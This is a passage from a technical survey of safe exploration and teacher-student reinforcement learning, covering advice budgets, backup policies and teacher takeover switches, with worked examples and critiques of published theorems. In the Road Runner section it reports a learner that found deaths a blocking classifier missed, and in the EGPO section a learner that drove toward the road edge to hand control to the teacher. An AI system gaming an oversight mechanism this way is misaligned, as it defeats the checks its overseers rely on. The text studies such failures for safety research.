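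To reduce that danger, the researchers shifted the curve towards shorter distances by the threshold divided by k, or about 0.08 here. The controller then acts about 20% of the time at a distance of 2.3 and 97% of the time at 2.7. A large k makes the curve resemble the original threshold, while a small k flattens the curve and increases the shift. At k = 1, the controller acts half the time even in a state that exactly matches a stored case, which leaves the learner little room to improve.

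PR-SRL also drops the copying phase. It starts exploring with an empty memory, so the controller chooses every action at first, and the learner acts more often as the memory fills. In an earlier test, PI-SRL reached similar final performance with a similar number of crashes whether or not it used the copying phase.

In the helicopter task, the shifted curve produced no crashes at k = 1, 3 or 6 in ten runs of 5,000 episodes each. At k = 6, the return was also close to PI-SRL's. Crashes reappeared at k = 12. The business simulation likewise had no bankruptcies up to k = 6 and some at k = 12.

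With k at 12 and no shift, the learner wrongly treated about 122 unknown states as known in each 6,000-step helicopter episode. The shift reduced this to about 47, but the number of known states that the learner wrongly treated as unknown rose from about 483 to 739. Since the controller is a program, the additional calls do little harm beyond some lost exploration.

These are strong results for a simulation, but they required a controller that never crashed, though it could fly poorly. When García and Fernández used one that crashed occasionally, PR-SRL still learned a nearly optimal policy and crashed far less than PI-SRL, but it did crash sometimes. With a controller that crashed constantly, both algorithms performed much worse.

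### Backup policies and safety checks

A learner can also decide when to hand over control by estimating danger directly. In *Safe exploration for reinforcement learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) call a step fatal if its reward is below a set limit. A *safety function* rates how safe each state is, and when the system reaches a critical state, a *backup policy* leads it back to a safe one.

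The backup policy fills the role of the simple controller. It maximises the worst single reward to come, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total. Suppose one route gives rewards of 40, 40 and −50, and another gives 1, 1 and 1. The first has the higher total, 30 against 3, but the backup policy takes the second because its worst reward is 1 instead of −50.

Hans and colleagues tested their method on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. Their learner gradually tries every action it classifies as safe in each state. This covers a small problem thoroughly but would take far too long with very many states and actions. The learner also needs a safety function that can rate any state it may reach. *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) later proposed an approach that does not need such a global function.

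In Geramifard's 2012 method, the designer specifies which states the learner must not enter. Before the learner carries out an action, the method uses a model of the environment to simulate that action many times, continuing each simulation with the actions of a *planner*, a program that already has a cautious plan for the task. If too many simulations reach a forbidden state, the planner's action replaces the learner's. With a limit of 5%, for instance, the robot could carry out its own action if 3 of 100 simulations ended over the edge, but not if 8 did.

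This check protects the robot on familiar edge squares as well as unfamiliar ones, and it can reject a move before the robot is in danger. But it depends on an accurate model. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the check will approve moves that send the robot over the edge. PI-SRL needs no such model, and its designer doesn't have to list the error states.

More recent work tries to add safety guarantees. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses several backup policies to identify a set of states where the system can always stay safe. Hand-designed backup controllers often make this set unnecessarily small, so the method trains one more backup policy by reinforcement learning to enlarge it. *SPoRt* (2025) bounds the probability that a new policy violates a safety rule, without needing a model of the environment.

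In 2026, Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli introduced a method that gives the learner a risk budget and restricts its choice of actions using a learned estimate of future harm. The method guarantees safety "in expectation", meaning on average, so an individual run can still go badly. It is therefore better suited to harm that can add up than to a fall that destroys the only robot.

### Asking where the learner has had no advice

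Looking up the nearest case works well when a state consists of a few measurements, but less well for images, because two pictures of the same place can differ in thousands of pixels. In *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020) instead used neural networks to measure how familiar a state was, with a technique called random network distillation.

The technique uses two networks with random starting weights. One never changes, and the other learns to predict the first one's output in the states it trains on. Its error is small in those states and similar ones, and larger elsewhere, so the error can serve as a measure of unfamiliarity. The learner divides the error by a threshold to get the probability of asking. With a threshold of 0.001, an error of 0.0004 gives a 40% chance of asking, and the learner always asks when the error is above 0.001,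 as long as it has advice budget left.

Ilhan and colleagues train the second network only on states in which the learner received advice, so the learner asks in states unlike those, even if it has often visited them alone. Getting past an edge square once by luck would not stop the robot from asking there next time. PI-SRL's memory works similarly at first, since a state far from every case becomes known only after the controller has acted in it.

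To see whether this mattered, the researchers used a nine-by-nine grid with pits and a goal, and had the teacher arrive a quarter of the way through training. By then, the learners that asked when they were uncertain, or when a state was new to them, had settled into poor policies. Their measured uncertainty and novelty were low, so they did not benefit from the teacher. The learner that asked according to advice novelty did benefit. The researchers reported how well the learners performed and how much advice they used, but not how often they fell into a pit, which ended the episode.

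They also compared the methods in five simplified Atari games, this time with the teacher present from the start. With a budget of 50,000 pieces of advice over 1.5 million steps, asking by advice novelty gave final scores 20% higher on average than asking at every step until the budget ran out. The average gain over that same baseline was 17% for asking in new states, 10% for asking when uncertain and 6% for asking at random.

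With 250,000 pieces of advice, the advantage of advice novelty fell to 17%, close to the 16% for random asking. The larger budget slowed learning in several games, and on the grid a learner that asked at every step did much worse with 50,000 pieces of advice than with 5,000. Ilhan and colleagues explain that a learner that follows its teacher for too long collects too little experience of acting on its own.

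## Advice started by the teacher under a limited budget

A robot that wrongly rates "down" as its best move will not ask for help, but an observer can still interrupt. In the early systems, the observer was a person. According to Baroglio's *Exploiting Qualitative Knowledge to Enhance Skill Acquisition*, the person in Clouse and Utgoff's system supplied an action when the learner was stuck. Maclin and Shavlik inserted the observer's typed rules into the neural network that estimated the learner's values, and later learning could refine those rules.

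Neither method gave the teacher a way to choose when to advise. Maclin and Shavlik found that advice raised the learner's expected reward at whatever stage of training the teacher gave it, and that further advice could raise it again, so their results gave little reason to prefer one moment to another. Timing matters, though, because people can't advise at every step. Baroglio objected that in many tasks a person can't follow what is happening, because the signals are forces and speeds that arrive in a fast, continuous stream.

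### Four ways to spend a budget

*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) treated deciding when to give advice as a problem in its own right. The teacher is an agent that has already learned the task and follows a fixed policy. It sees every state the learner reaches and can recommend an action there, but only a fixed number of times. It has no access to the learner's internal workings, and the two need to share only the same set of actions.

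The main reason for the limit was that Torrey and Taylor hoped such agents would one day teach people, who have limited patience. They also pointed out that some settings restrict communication, and that too much advice from a very different teacher could hold a learner back. They thought that nobody could calculate the best way to spend a budget except in the simplest problems, so they compared four rules of thumb:

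- In *early advising*, the teacher advises in every state until the budget runs out, because a beginner knows least.
- In *importance advising*, the teacher advises only in states whose importance reaches a threshold.
- In *mistake correcting*, the learner announces its next action, and the teacher advises only if the state is important and the action differs from its own choice.
- In *predictive advising*, the learner announces nothing. The teacher predicts the learner's action from its past behaviour and otherwise follows the rule for correcting mistakes.

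The importance of a state comes from the teacher's own Q-values:

importance = teacher's highest Q-value in the state − teacher's lowest Q-value in the state

Clouse's learner computes the same gap to decide whether to ask, but it asks when the gap is small, because a small gap in half-finished values is a sign of doubt. A robot whose entries are all zero would therefore ask on every square. In a trained teacher's values, a large gap is a sign that the choice matters, because one move leads to much more reward than another. The teacher's gap is more than 100 on an edge square, so the teacher would interrupt there, but less than 1 in the middle of the floor, where it would keep its advice for later.

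Suppose the robot reaches four squares in the order below, whatever advice it gets. The teacher's values are based on the rewards and the discount of 0.9 from the first example.

| Square | Teacher's highest value | Teacher's lowest value | Importance | What the robot is about to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the floor, eight moves from the station | 4.8 | 3.9 | 0.9 | Left (a mistake) |
| Fifth edge square | 5.9 | −100 | 105.9 | Right (correct) |
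| Seventh edge square | 7.3 | −100 | 107.3 | Down (a mistake) |
| Ninth edge square | 9.0 | −100 | 109.0 | Down (a mistake) |

With a budget of two and a threshold of 50, the strategies lead to different outcomes:

| Strategy | Where the teacher advises | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Early advising | Middle of the floor, fifth edge square | The robot falls from the seventh |
| Importance advising | Fifth and seventh edge squares | The robot falls from the ninth |
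| Mistake correcting | Seventh and ninth edge squares | No fall |
| Predictive advising, if every prediction is right | Seventh and ninth edge squares | No fall |

Importance advising wastes half its budget on the fifth edge square, where the robot was going to move right anyway. Predictive advising can fail when its predictions are wrong. A teacher that has just seen the robot move right along the edge may expect it to do so again on the seventh square, so it stays silent and the robot falls. Mistake correcting also needs its threshold, because at a threshold of zero the teacher would use one of its two pieces of advice on the harmless mistake in the middle of the floor.

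The lowest values in the table are −100 only because the teacher has fallen before, perhaps in a simulator. If it had never tried "down" on the fifth edge square, the importance there could be only 5.9, far below the threshold, and the teacher would let the robot fall.

Torrey and Taylor found that learners benefit much more from advice when their initial values are low. Suppose every entry in the robot's table starts at 20, higher than any reward it can earn, which is a common way to encourage exploration. The teacher advises "right" on an edge square, and the ordinary update with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers that entry from 20 to 19. The other three entries for that square are still 20, so on its next visit the robot prefers every untried move, including "down", to the one the teacher recommended.

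### What the experiments found

Torrey and Taylor tested the four strategies in Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze, and in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In Pac-Man, the teacher could give up to 1,000 pieces of advice, about half as many as the steps in one well-played game, and the learners trained for 1,000 games. In Mountain Car, the budget was 100, also fewer than the steps in one good run.

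The Pac-Man agents given a simple description of the game, with 16 features, eventually averaged about 2,600 points, while those given 7 carefully designed features averaged about 3,800. When teacher and learner both had the 16 features, all four strategies sped up learning. With the 7 features, the benefit of the same thousand hints depended on when the teacher gave them. Early advising was statistically no better than no advice, importance advising did somewhat better, predictive advising did better again, and mistake correcting did best.

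The better strategies also took longer to use up their advice. When the teacher and learner both used 7 features, the best version of importance advising spread its 1,000 pieces of advice over 20 games, predictive advising over 60 and mistake correcting over 100.

A teacher can help a learner with more potential than its own if it advises only when it expects a mistake. When 16-feature agents taught 7-feature learners, mistake correcting and predictive advising sped up learning, and the learners went on to overtake their teachers. Early advising and importance advising neither helped nor harmed the learners measurably.

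Predictive advising did well in Pac-Man as long as the teacher could guess the learner's moves, which it usually did correctly at least about 80% of the time. Accuracy dropped to 61% when 7-feature teachers watched 16-feature learners, and predictive advising then did slightly worse than importance advising. In Mountain Car, the teacher guessed correctly only 44% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three actions. In three of the four pairings that Torrey and Taylor showed, predictive advising was no better than early advising. A learner is hard to predict because its behavior keeps changing, so the teacher has few recent observations to rely on and the older ones are misleading.

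Two features of the experiments limit these conclusions. Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for every teacher and learner and reported the best. Early advising has no threshold to tune, so the comparison favours the other three strategies, and a designer with one chance to train would have to guess the threshold. They also measured learning speed, using the area under the learning curve, but did not report how often the ghosts caught each learner during training, so the experiments don't show whether advice in important states prevented damage.

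Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, added a fifth strategy, *alternate advising*, in which the teacher advises at regular intervals, such as every fifth step, so that the budget lasts longer and covers more of the task. They also criticized the importance formula because it uses only the highest and lowest Q-values and leaves out the actions in between. They proposed replacing the gap between those two values with the variance of the teacher's Q-values or with their average distance from the mean.

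| Teacher's values for four actions | Gap | Variance | Average distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 5, 3, 0 | 8 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 8, 8, 8, 0 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 12 | 3 |

Both new measures distinguish the state with evenly spread values from the state with one bad action. But neither distinguishes a state with one bad action and three good ones from a state with three bad actions and one good one. That difference matters a great deal for safety, because a learner choosing at random picks a bad action a quarter of the time in the first state and three-quarters of the time in the second.

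Taylor and colleagues extended the tests to a fight between two units in the strategy game StarCraft, where timing is critical. The learner controls a soldier that can shoot over a barrier. Its enemy can only fight up close, where it always wins. The learner loses 0.3 points per step, so a soldier that wanders for the full 1,000 steps loses 300. Some learners discovered that they lost only about 15 points by walking straight at the enemy and dying, and settled for that. The best outcome, shooting the enemy from behind cover without being hit, scores about 20. A learner that has settled on a quick death is unlikely to look for the safe firing position by itself, but a teacher can send it there.

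A learner can get more from a limited budget by reusing advice. In a random environment, carrying out an advised action once may not be enough to learn its value. In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020) let learners repeat earlier advice instead of asking again, and these learners did significantly better than those using existing methods without reuse. All these strategies also depend on the teacher being good. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) found that how much a teacher's score varies relative to its average matters too.

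### The cost of watching

An advice budget limits how often the teacher speaks, but not how long it has to watch. In the four-square example, the early adviser stops after watching two squares. The importance adviser watches three to find two worth advising on. The corrector watches all four and also has to see each intended action before the robot carries it out, so the robot must announce its move and wait. This adds a little communication if the teacher is a program, but a human teacher has to watch constantly even though the robot is usually doing nothing wrong. Torrey and Taylor treated mistake correcting mainly as an upper limit on what the other strategies could achieve, since the extra communication may not be practical.

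Amir, Kamar and colleagues measured how much of the teacher's attention advising takes in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016), and tried to reduce it by dividing the work. The learner decides when to ask for the teacher's attention, and the teacher then looks at the state and decides whether to use any of its limited advice there. After giving advice, the teacher keeps watching until the learner is back on course, because it is already following the learner and can judge the next few states well.

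The experiments used Pac-Man with the 7-feature description, and learners that had already trained alone for 100 games. In the most successful joint version, the learner computes importance from its own Q-values and asks for the teacher's attention if it is above 50. The teacher then advises if its own importance value is above 200 and the learner's intended action is wrong.

| Who notices the moment | States the teacher had to assess | Games until the budget ran out |
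|---|---|---|
| The teacher alone, correcting mistakes in important states | 72,382 | 90 |
| The learner asks in states it considers important, then the teacher decides | 64,711 | 140 |
| The learner alone, asking in unfamiliar states | 6,359 | Under 40 |

Correcting mistakes produced by far the fastest learning of any strategy in which the teacher or the learner alone decided when advice was given. After 200 games with the teacher, learners averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 for the next best of these strategies. The joint scheme, in which both decided, did about as well as correcting mistakes, with a slightly higher average, and reduced the number of states the teacher had to assess by about 11%.

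That is a small saving for a learner that asked for attention in only about half of the states. The teacher found fewer mistakes per game, so the budget lasted 50 games longer and the teacher kept watching for longer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the teacher's circumstances. Amir and colleagues give the example of a person in a self-driving car, who is there for the whole journey anyway and benefits from every moment of not watching the road. An expert who has come to a laboratory to train a robot would care more about the length of the session, which the joint scheme increased by more than half.

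The saving was larger for better learners. When they had trained alone for 300 games instead of 100, the joint scheme spared the teacher 92,163 states compared with only correcting mistakes, and lengthened the teaching period by just 10 games. However, these learners also had less to gain from advice.

Amir and colleagues also tried the joint scheme with a learner that asked either when it was uncertain (by Clouse's small-gap rule) or when the state was unfamiliar. Both versions did worse than a learner that asked for attention at random half the time. Much of the reason is that the learner's values come to resemble the teacher's, so a learner that asks when its gap is small keeps calling the teacher to states where the teacher's gap is also small and the teacher sees no advice worth giving. Asking when the learner's gap is large raises many false alarms but misses fewer of the states that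 matter.

That result comes from a game in which a single wrong turn can be fatal. Amir and colleagues expect importance to be a poor guide where every action is easily reversed, such as when a robot maps new territory, and think uncertainty and unfamiliarity would work better there. Unfamiliarity did relatively better when they trained learners in a version of Pac-Man without power pellets, which let the player eat the ghosts, and then moved the learners to the full game. Those given no advice never found out what the pellets were for, while those given advice improved quickly. Asking in unfamiliar states took much less of the teacher's attention than asking when uncertain.

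### Calling the teacher only after a failure

With language models, the scarce resource is often money. A company may run a small model on its own machines and pay for each call to a larger one. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When and What to Teach*, studied this arrangement for web agents, which are programs that do tasks in a browser by clicking and typing. The learner attempts each task alone, and the system considers calling the teacher only if the attempt fails. The teacher then does the whole task from the beginning, so it provides a demonstration rather than advice on a single step.

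The learner was a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, and the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024. Neither was close to the best available in 2026. The teacher failed many of the tasks itself, completing 84 of 125 in MiniWoB, a set of short exercises such as filling in forms, and 73 of 150 in TimeWarp, which has longer tasks. Calling the teacher on a task it cannot do costs money and gives the learner nothing to learn from.

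The rule for spending the budget therefore estimates whether the teacher is likely to succeed:

1. The system records the description of every task on which it has called the teacher, and whether the teacher succeeded.
2. After a new failure, it finds the most similar tasks in the record and gives each a weight, which is larger for closer matches.
3. It divides the weight of the tasks the teacher completed by the total weight.
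4. It calls the teacher if the result reaches a threshold, which was 0.35 in MiniWoB and 0.30 in TimeWarp. It also calls the teacher if the total weight is below 0.5, because it then knows too little about tasks of this kind.

Suppose the record holds three similar tasks with weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. If the teacher completed only the least similar one, the estimate is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, and the system moves on to the next task without help. If the teacher completed only the most similar one, the estimate is 0.7 / 1.5, or about 0.47, and the system calls the teacher. Since only calls add to the record, a few unlucky failures by the teacher could keep the learner from getting help with similar tasks for a long time.

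Unlike importance advising, which reserves the teacher's advice for states where the choice of action matters most, this rule reserves it for tasks the teacher can probably do, whether or not those tasks matter.

When the teacher succeeds, the system has two attempts at the same task, one good and one bad. It trains the learner to make the teacher's actions more likely and its own failed actions less likely. One of the two training methods, SimPO, minimizes

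loss = −log σ(2 × (T − L) − 0.5)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. T is the average log-probability that the learner gives to the teacher's actions, and L is the same average for its own failed actions. If T is −1.2 and L is −0.4, the learner still gives its failed actions the higher average, and the loss is about 2.2. If training moves T to −0.5 and L to −1.0, the loss falls to about 0.5. The other method, DPO, makes a similar comparison but measures both averages relative to a frozen copy of the learner.

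The contrast between the attempts was essential. Learners that trained only on the teacher's successes completed an average of 29 tasks in MiniWoB and 17 in TimeWarp, compared with 30 and 14 for the learner without any teaching.

To save computation, the system trains on only a few turns from each attempt, three in MiniWoB and four in TimeWarp. It keeps the turns from the teacher's attempt that the learner was least likely to produce, and the turns from the failed attempt that the learner was most likely to produce and so to repeat. In one exercise, the learner had to enter an item beginning with "Gua" and ending with "uam". The teacher typed the start, picked "Guam" from the suggestions, edited it to "Guaguam" and submitted it. The system kept the edit and the typing that opened the suggestions, but dropped the final click, which the learner could already do. From the failed attempt, it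 kept the premature submission and the misspelled "Guamau".

The table compares full teaching, which calls the teacher after every failure and trains on complete attempts, with selective teaching, which uses the calling rule and trains on the shortened attempts. The figures are averages over repeated runs. A PFLOP is a million billion arithmetic operations.

| Tasks and training method | Tasks completed, full → selective | Teacher calls, full → selective | Learner's computation in PFLOPs, full → selective |
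|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DPO | 37.5 → 40.5 | 87 → 65 | 16.7 → 8.5 |
| MiniWoB, SimPO | 44.5 → 40.5 | 76.5 → 63.5 | 10.9 → 5.9 |
| TimeWarp, DPO | 41 → 39 | 105 → 76.5 | 60.3 → 20.4 |
| TimeWarp, SimPO | 50 → 46 | 97.5 → 77 | 38.0 → 19.9 |

On average, selective teaching reduced teacher calls by 22.6% and the learner's computation by 52.1%. Zhang and colleagues describe the success rates as comparable, but they fell by 5% to 9% in three of the four comparisons. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the price of a call and how serious a failed task is.

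The calling rule itself contributed less than these savings suggest. In one set of MiniWoB runs, the teacher failed on 41 of 87 calls (47%) under full teaching and on 28 of 66 (42%) under selective teaching. In a replay of 111 TimeWarp failures, 40 of which the teacher could solve, the rule's 85 calls covered 35 of the solvable failures, compared with about 31 for the same number of random calls. The rule would help even less with a teacher that rarely failed.

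With this arrangement, the teacher doesn't have to watch the learner, but needs a reliable signal that the learner has failed. The benchmarks provide that signal automatically. On a live website, however, an order for the wrong item may look like a success until the parcel arrives. The teacher's help also comes too late to stop that order.

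## Teachers who take over control

A takeover stops a bad action before it reaches the environment. The learner proposes an action, and a switch sends on either that action or the teacher's. Control passes back and forth between two policies, which together make up a *mixed policy*:

π_b(a|s) = T(s) × π_t(a|s) + (1 − T(s)) × π_s(a|s)

The mixed policy π_b(a|s) gives the probability that the robot carries out action a in state s. It equals the teacher's policy π_t where the teacher has control (T(s) = 1) and the learner's policy π_s where the learner has control (T(s) = 0). The mixed policy determines how much damage happens during training. After training, the teacher leaves and the robot follows only π_s.

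Rosenstein and Barto (2004), in *Reinforcement learning with supervision by a stable controller*, have the teacher, a stable controller, act at the same time as the learner. The robot carries out the weighted average described earlier, in which k is the learner's share of control. A designer can raise k as the learner improves, gradually shifting control from the teacher to the learner.

Blending weakens a dangerous action but may not remove it. If the learner steers 90 degrees towards the drop, the teacher steers 30 degrees away from it and k is 0.5, the robot still steers 30 degrees towards the drop. The average of two safe actions can also be unsafe. If there is a post straight ahead and the learner steers 20 degrees left while the teacher steers 20 degrees right, the average drives the robot into the post. A switch avoids both problems and also works for moves such as "up" and "right",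 which have no average.

### A person at the switch

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train game-playing agents without a single catastrophe. Their method had three stages:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched a new learner play a slowed-down Atari game. Whenever the learner proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the learner received a penalty.
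2. The researchers trained an image classifier, the *Blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions about what to block.
3. The person left. The game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours, and the Blocker checked every action.

Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose which outcomes to count as catastrophes: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the learner's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on Level 1 of Road Runner. A player can avoid all of these at the last moment, so the person blocking the learner's actions needed no skill at the game. By contrast, blocking the last action before a lost point in Pong would not help, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

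Learners without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker controlling the switch, learners caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. At the lower rate, a learner that trains for 10 million frames still dies about 1,000 times.

Road Runner was harder partly because the learner could gain by dying. A death at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of Level 1, where the learner earned more points than on Level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the learner learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker missed these deaths because that position looks different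 from the others. The death rate rose almost to that of a learner without oversight.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. Retraining cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, to the final figure of one in 10,000 frames. A classifier that makes few mistakes on a fixed set of test images may still fail to prevent deaths, because the learner tries millions of actions and repeats whatever earns points, in effect searching for the classifier's mistakes.

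The Blocker also has to stay in place permanently. When Saunders and colleagues gave the learner large penalties for catastrophes without blocking them, the catastrophes became rare but never stopped. In Pong, the researchers traced this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old lessons as it learns new ones. Even after a learner had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. The Pong Blocker did work without changes on other learners, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes.

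The greatest obstacle was human time, which Saunders and colleagues estimated with a simple formula:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

The safer the learner is at the start, the longer a person has to watch it before the Blocker has enough examples to imitate. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker needed 120 examples, which comes to about 4.4 hours (0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds). But once a learner has found out how to avoid catastrophes, it attempts one only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples from it would take about 110 days.

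The researchers estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, because a learner of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. They suggested having learners seek out catastrophes early, or letting the person rest while the learner is in places the Blocker already covers. The second idea would need a signal that detects every new danger.

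### Taking over when an action is unlike the teacher's

A trained policy can watch every step without tiring, but it needs a rule for when to take over. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, used the teacher's own probabilities. Their method, EGPO, lets the learner's action a through only if

π_t(a|s) ≥ η

where η is a threshold that the designer chooses. Otherwise the teacher picks the action. Suppose that on an edge square the teacher moves right with probability 0.90, up with 0.08 and left with 0.02, and practically never moves down. With η at 0.05, the learner may move right or up. The switch blocks "down", which is fatal, and also "left", which merely wastes time. The rule measures how unusual an action is for the teacher and uses that as a sign of danger.

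If the teacher is safe, its safety carries over to the mixed policy. An unsafe action can get through only if the teacher would take it fairly often, and a safe teacher rarely takes unsafe actions. Peng and colleagues assume that the teacher's chance of an unsafe action is at most ε in any state, and prove that

expected failures ≤ ε / (1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + K × γ / (1 − γ))

Here γ is the discount, so later failures count for less. K measures how much freedom the switch leaves. On the grid, it is the largest number of moves that the switch allows in any one state. If ε is 0.0001, γ is 0.99, η is 0.05 and K is 2, the limit is 0.01 × (1 + 20 + 198) = 2.19 failures. The same assumption gives a limit of 0.01 for the teacher acting alone, so the theorem's limit is far higher than a designer would accept. The theorem is more useful for showing that doubling the teacher's failure rate doubles the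 limit and that a stricter threshold lowers it.

Peng and colleagues tested EGPO in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The teacher reached its destination in 86% of test drives and averaged 1.26 collisions per drive. After about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of simulated driving, the learner reached its destination in 85% of drives without the teacher and averaged 0.56 collisions. Almost no collisions occurred during training. With teachers that succeeded in only 60% or 30% of drives, training was more dangerous and the learners earned lower returns.

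A hand-written switch that gave the teacher control whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road did worse. Its learners succeeded in only 57% of drives, because a short list of rules doesn't cover every danger. EGPO also has to limit how often the learner triggers a takeover. Without that limit, the learner drove straight for the edge of the road, left the driving to the teacher, and never completed a test drive alone.

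EGPO's teacher has to be good at the learner's task. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) contrasts this teacher with a guide whose only skill is staying safe. The guide can therefore protect learners with different goals. It resembles the simple controllers discussed earlier.

### Taking over when the learner's choice costs too much

The learner may have a better idea than the teacher. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. The learner wants to overtake, but the cautious teacher always stays behind. If the teacher takes control whenever the learner's action differs too much from what the teacher would do, it takes over every time the learner pulls out. The learner never finishes overtaking, so it never finds out that overtaking is better. It can learn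 to drive like its teacher but has little chance of driving better.

Xue and colleagues analyse a version of this rule that differs slightly from EGPO's. The teacher takes over if

average of log π_s(a|s) < ε, with a drawn from the teacher's policy

EGPO measures how likely the learner's action is under the teacher's policy, while this formula measures how likely the teacher's actions are under the learner's policy. Suppose the teacher moves right with probability 0.9 and up with probability 0.1. A learner that gives those moves probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.9 × log 0.5 + 0.1 × log 0.4, or about −0.7. If the threshold is −1, this learner keeps control. A learner that gives them probabilities of 0.05 and 0.9 scores about −2.7 and loses control. Both measures penalize the learner for disagreeing with the teacher, even when the disagreement is harmless.

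Their own method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), compares values instead. The teacher takes over if

V_t(s) − average of Q_t(s, a) > ε, with a drawn from the learner's policy

V_t(s) is the total future reward the teacher expects if it drives from state s onward. Q_t(s, a) is the total it expects if the learner first takes action a and the teacher drives afterwards. The difference, V_t(s) − Q_t(s, a), is the reward the teacher expects to lose by letting the learner choose that one action. The table applies EGPO's rule with η = 0.05 and the value rule with ε = 0.1 to made-up numbers, with V_t(s) = 50.

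| What the learner is set on doing | Probability under the teacher's policy | Teacher's value for that action | EGPO's rule | Value rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the slow car | 0.999 | 50 | Learner drives | Learner drives |
| Pull out to overtake | 0.001 | 49.95 | Teacher takes over | Learner drives |
| Speed up towards the slow car | 0 | 30 | Teacher takes over | Teacher takes over |

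The teacher doesn't have to know how to overtake. The switch allows the car to pull out for a moment because doing so and then letting the teacher steer back reduces performance very little. At the next step, the switch makes the same comparison from the car's new position, so a series of small deviations can add up to a complete overtake.

The value rule is weak near a drop because it averages over every action the learner might take. Suppose the teacher's value is 9 for moving right along the edge and −100 for moving down. A learner that moves right 99.95% of the time and down 0.05% of the time has an expected loss of 0.0005 × 109, or about 0.05. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so the learner keeps control and falls about once every 2,000 steps on the edge. EGPO's switch checks the action the learner has chosen, so it would block every move down.

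### What the theorems guarantee

Xue and colleagues compare the two rules by the expected return of the mixed policy, J(π_b), and that of the teacher, J(π_t). For the rule based on actions, they prove that

J(π_t) − M ≤ J(π_b) ≤ J(π_t) + M, where M = √2 × (1 − β) × R_max × √(H − ε) / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest reward for one step, and H is the average entropy of the teacher's policy, which is higher when the teacher's choices vary more. β is the rate of takeovers, with extra weight on states where the two policies differ most. In words, the mixed policy's return can't be much lower or much higher than the teacher's.

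Xue and colleagues use the upper limit to explain why a weak teacher holds the learner back, but with realistic numbers the limit is too loose to restrict the learner. For the teacher that moves right 90% of the time, whose entropy is about 0.33, a threshold of −1, β of 0.2, γ of 0.99 and a largest reward of 1 give an M of about 13,000, while no policy can earn a return above 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The overtaking example and the experiments support the claim better than the theorem does.

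The value rule has a lower limit and no upper one:

J(π_b) ≥ J(π_t) − (1 − β) × ε / (1 − γ)

Each time the learner keeps control, its choice loses at most ε by the teacher's estimate. At a discount of 0.99, the weights on all present and future steps add up to 100. If the teacher controls 20% of that weight, the learner controls the other 80. With ε at 0.1, the total loss is at most 80 × 0.1 = 8. If the teacher alone would earn 60, the mixed policy earns at least 52, and it may earn much more than 60.

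This calculation treats β as the plain share of steps under the teacher's control, while Xue and colleagues define it with the extra weighting. In their appendix, they restate the theorem without the factor (1 − β), which gives a maximum loss of 10 in this example, the safer number to use. The theorem assumes that the teacher's values are exact.

To cover safety, Xue and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to η times the cost of any damage. (This η is a price and has nothing to do with EGPO's threshold.) The expected cost during training, C(π_b), then satisfies

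C(π_b) ≤ C(π_t) + (1 − β) × ε / (η × (1 − γ)) + (J(π_b) − J(π_t)) / η

Suppose the teacher alone would crash 3 times, η is 2 and the mixed policy earns 10 more reward than the teacher. With the other numbers as before, the limit is 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 crashes. The last term grows with the extra reward because the rule allows more crashes when the mixed policy earns more. Raising η to 20 reduces the limit to 3 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 3.9 crashes.

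No setting of η reduces the first term. If the teacher would crash 50 times on its own, the limit is at least 50, which gives no protection. The safety guarantee therefore depends directly on how often the teacher crashes, although Xue and colleagues describe it as unaffected by the teacher's performance. Their description can hold for how well the teacher drives in other respects, since a slow teacher may still be careful.

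A further theorem concerns what happens when the teacher leaves. The learner trains on states that the mixed policy reaches, and alone it may end up in others. Xue and colleagues prove that

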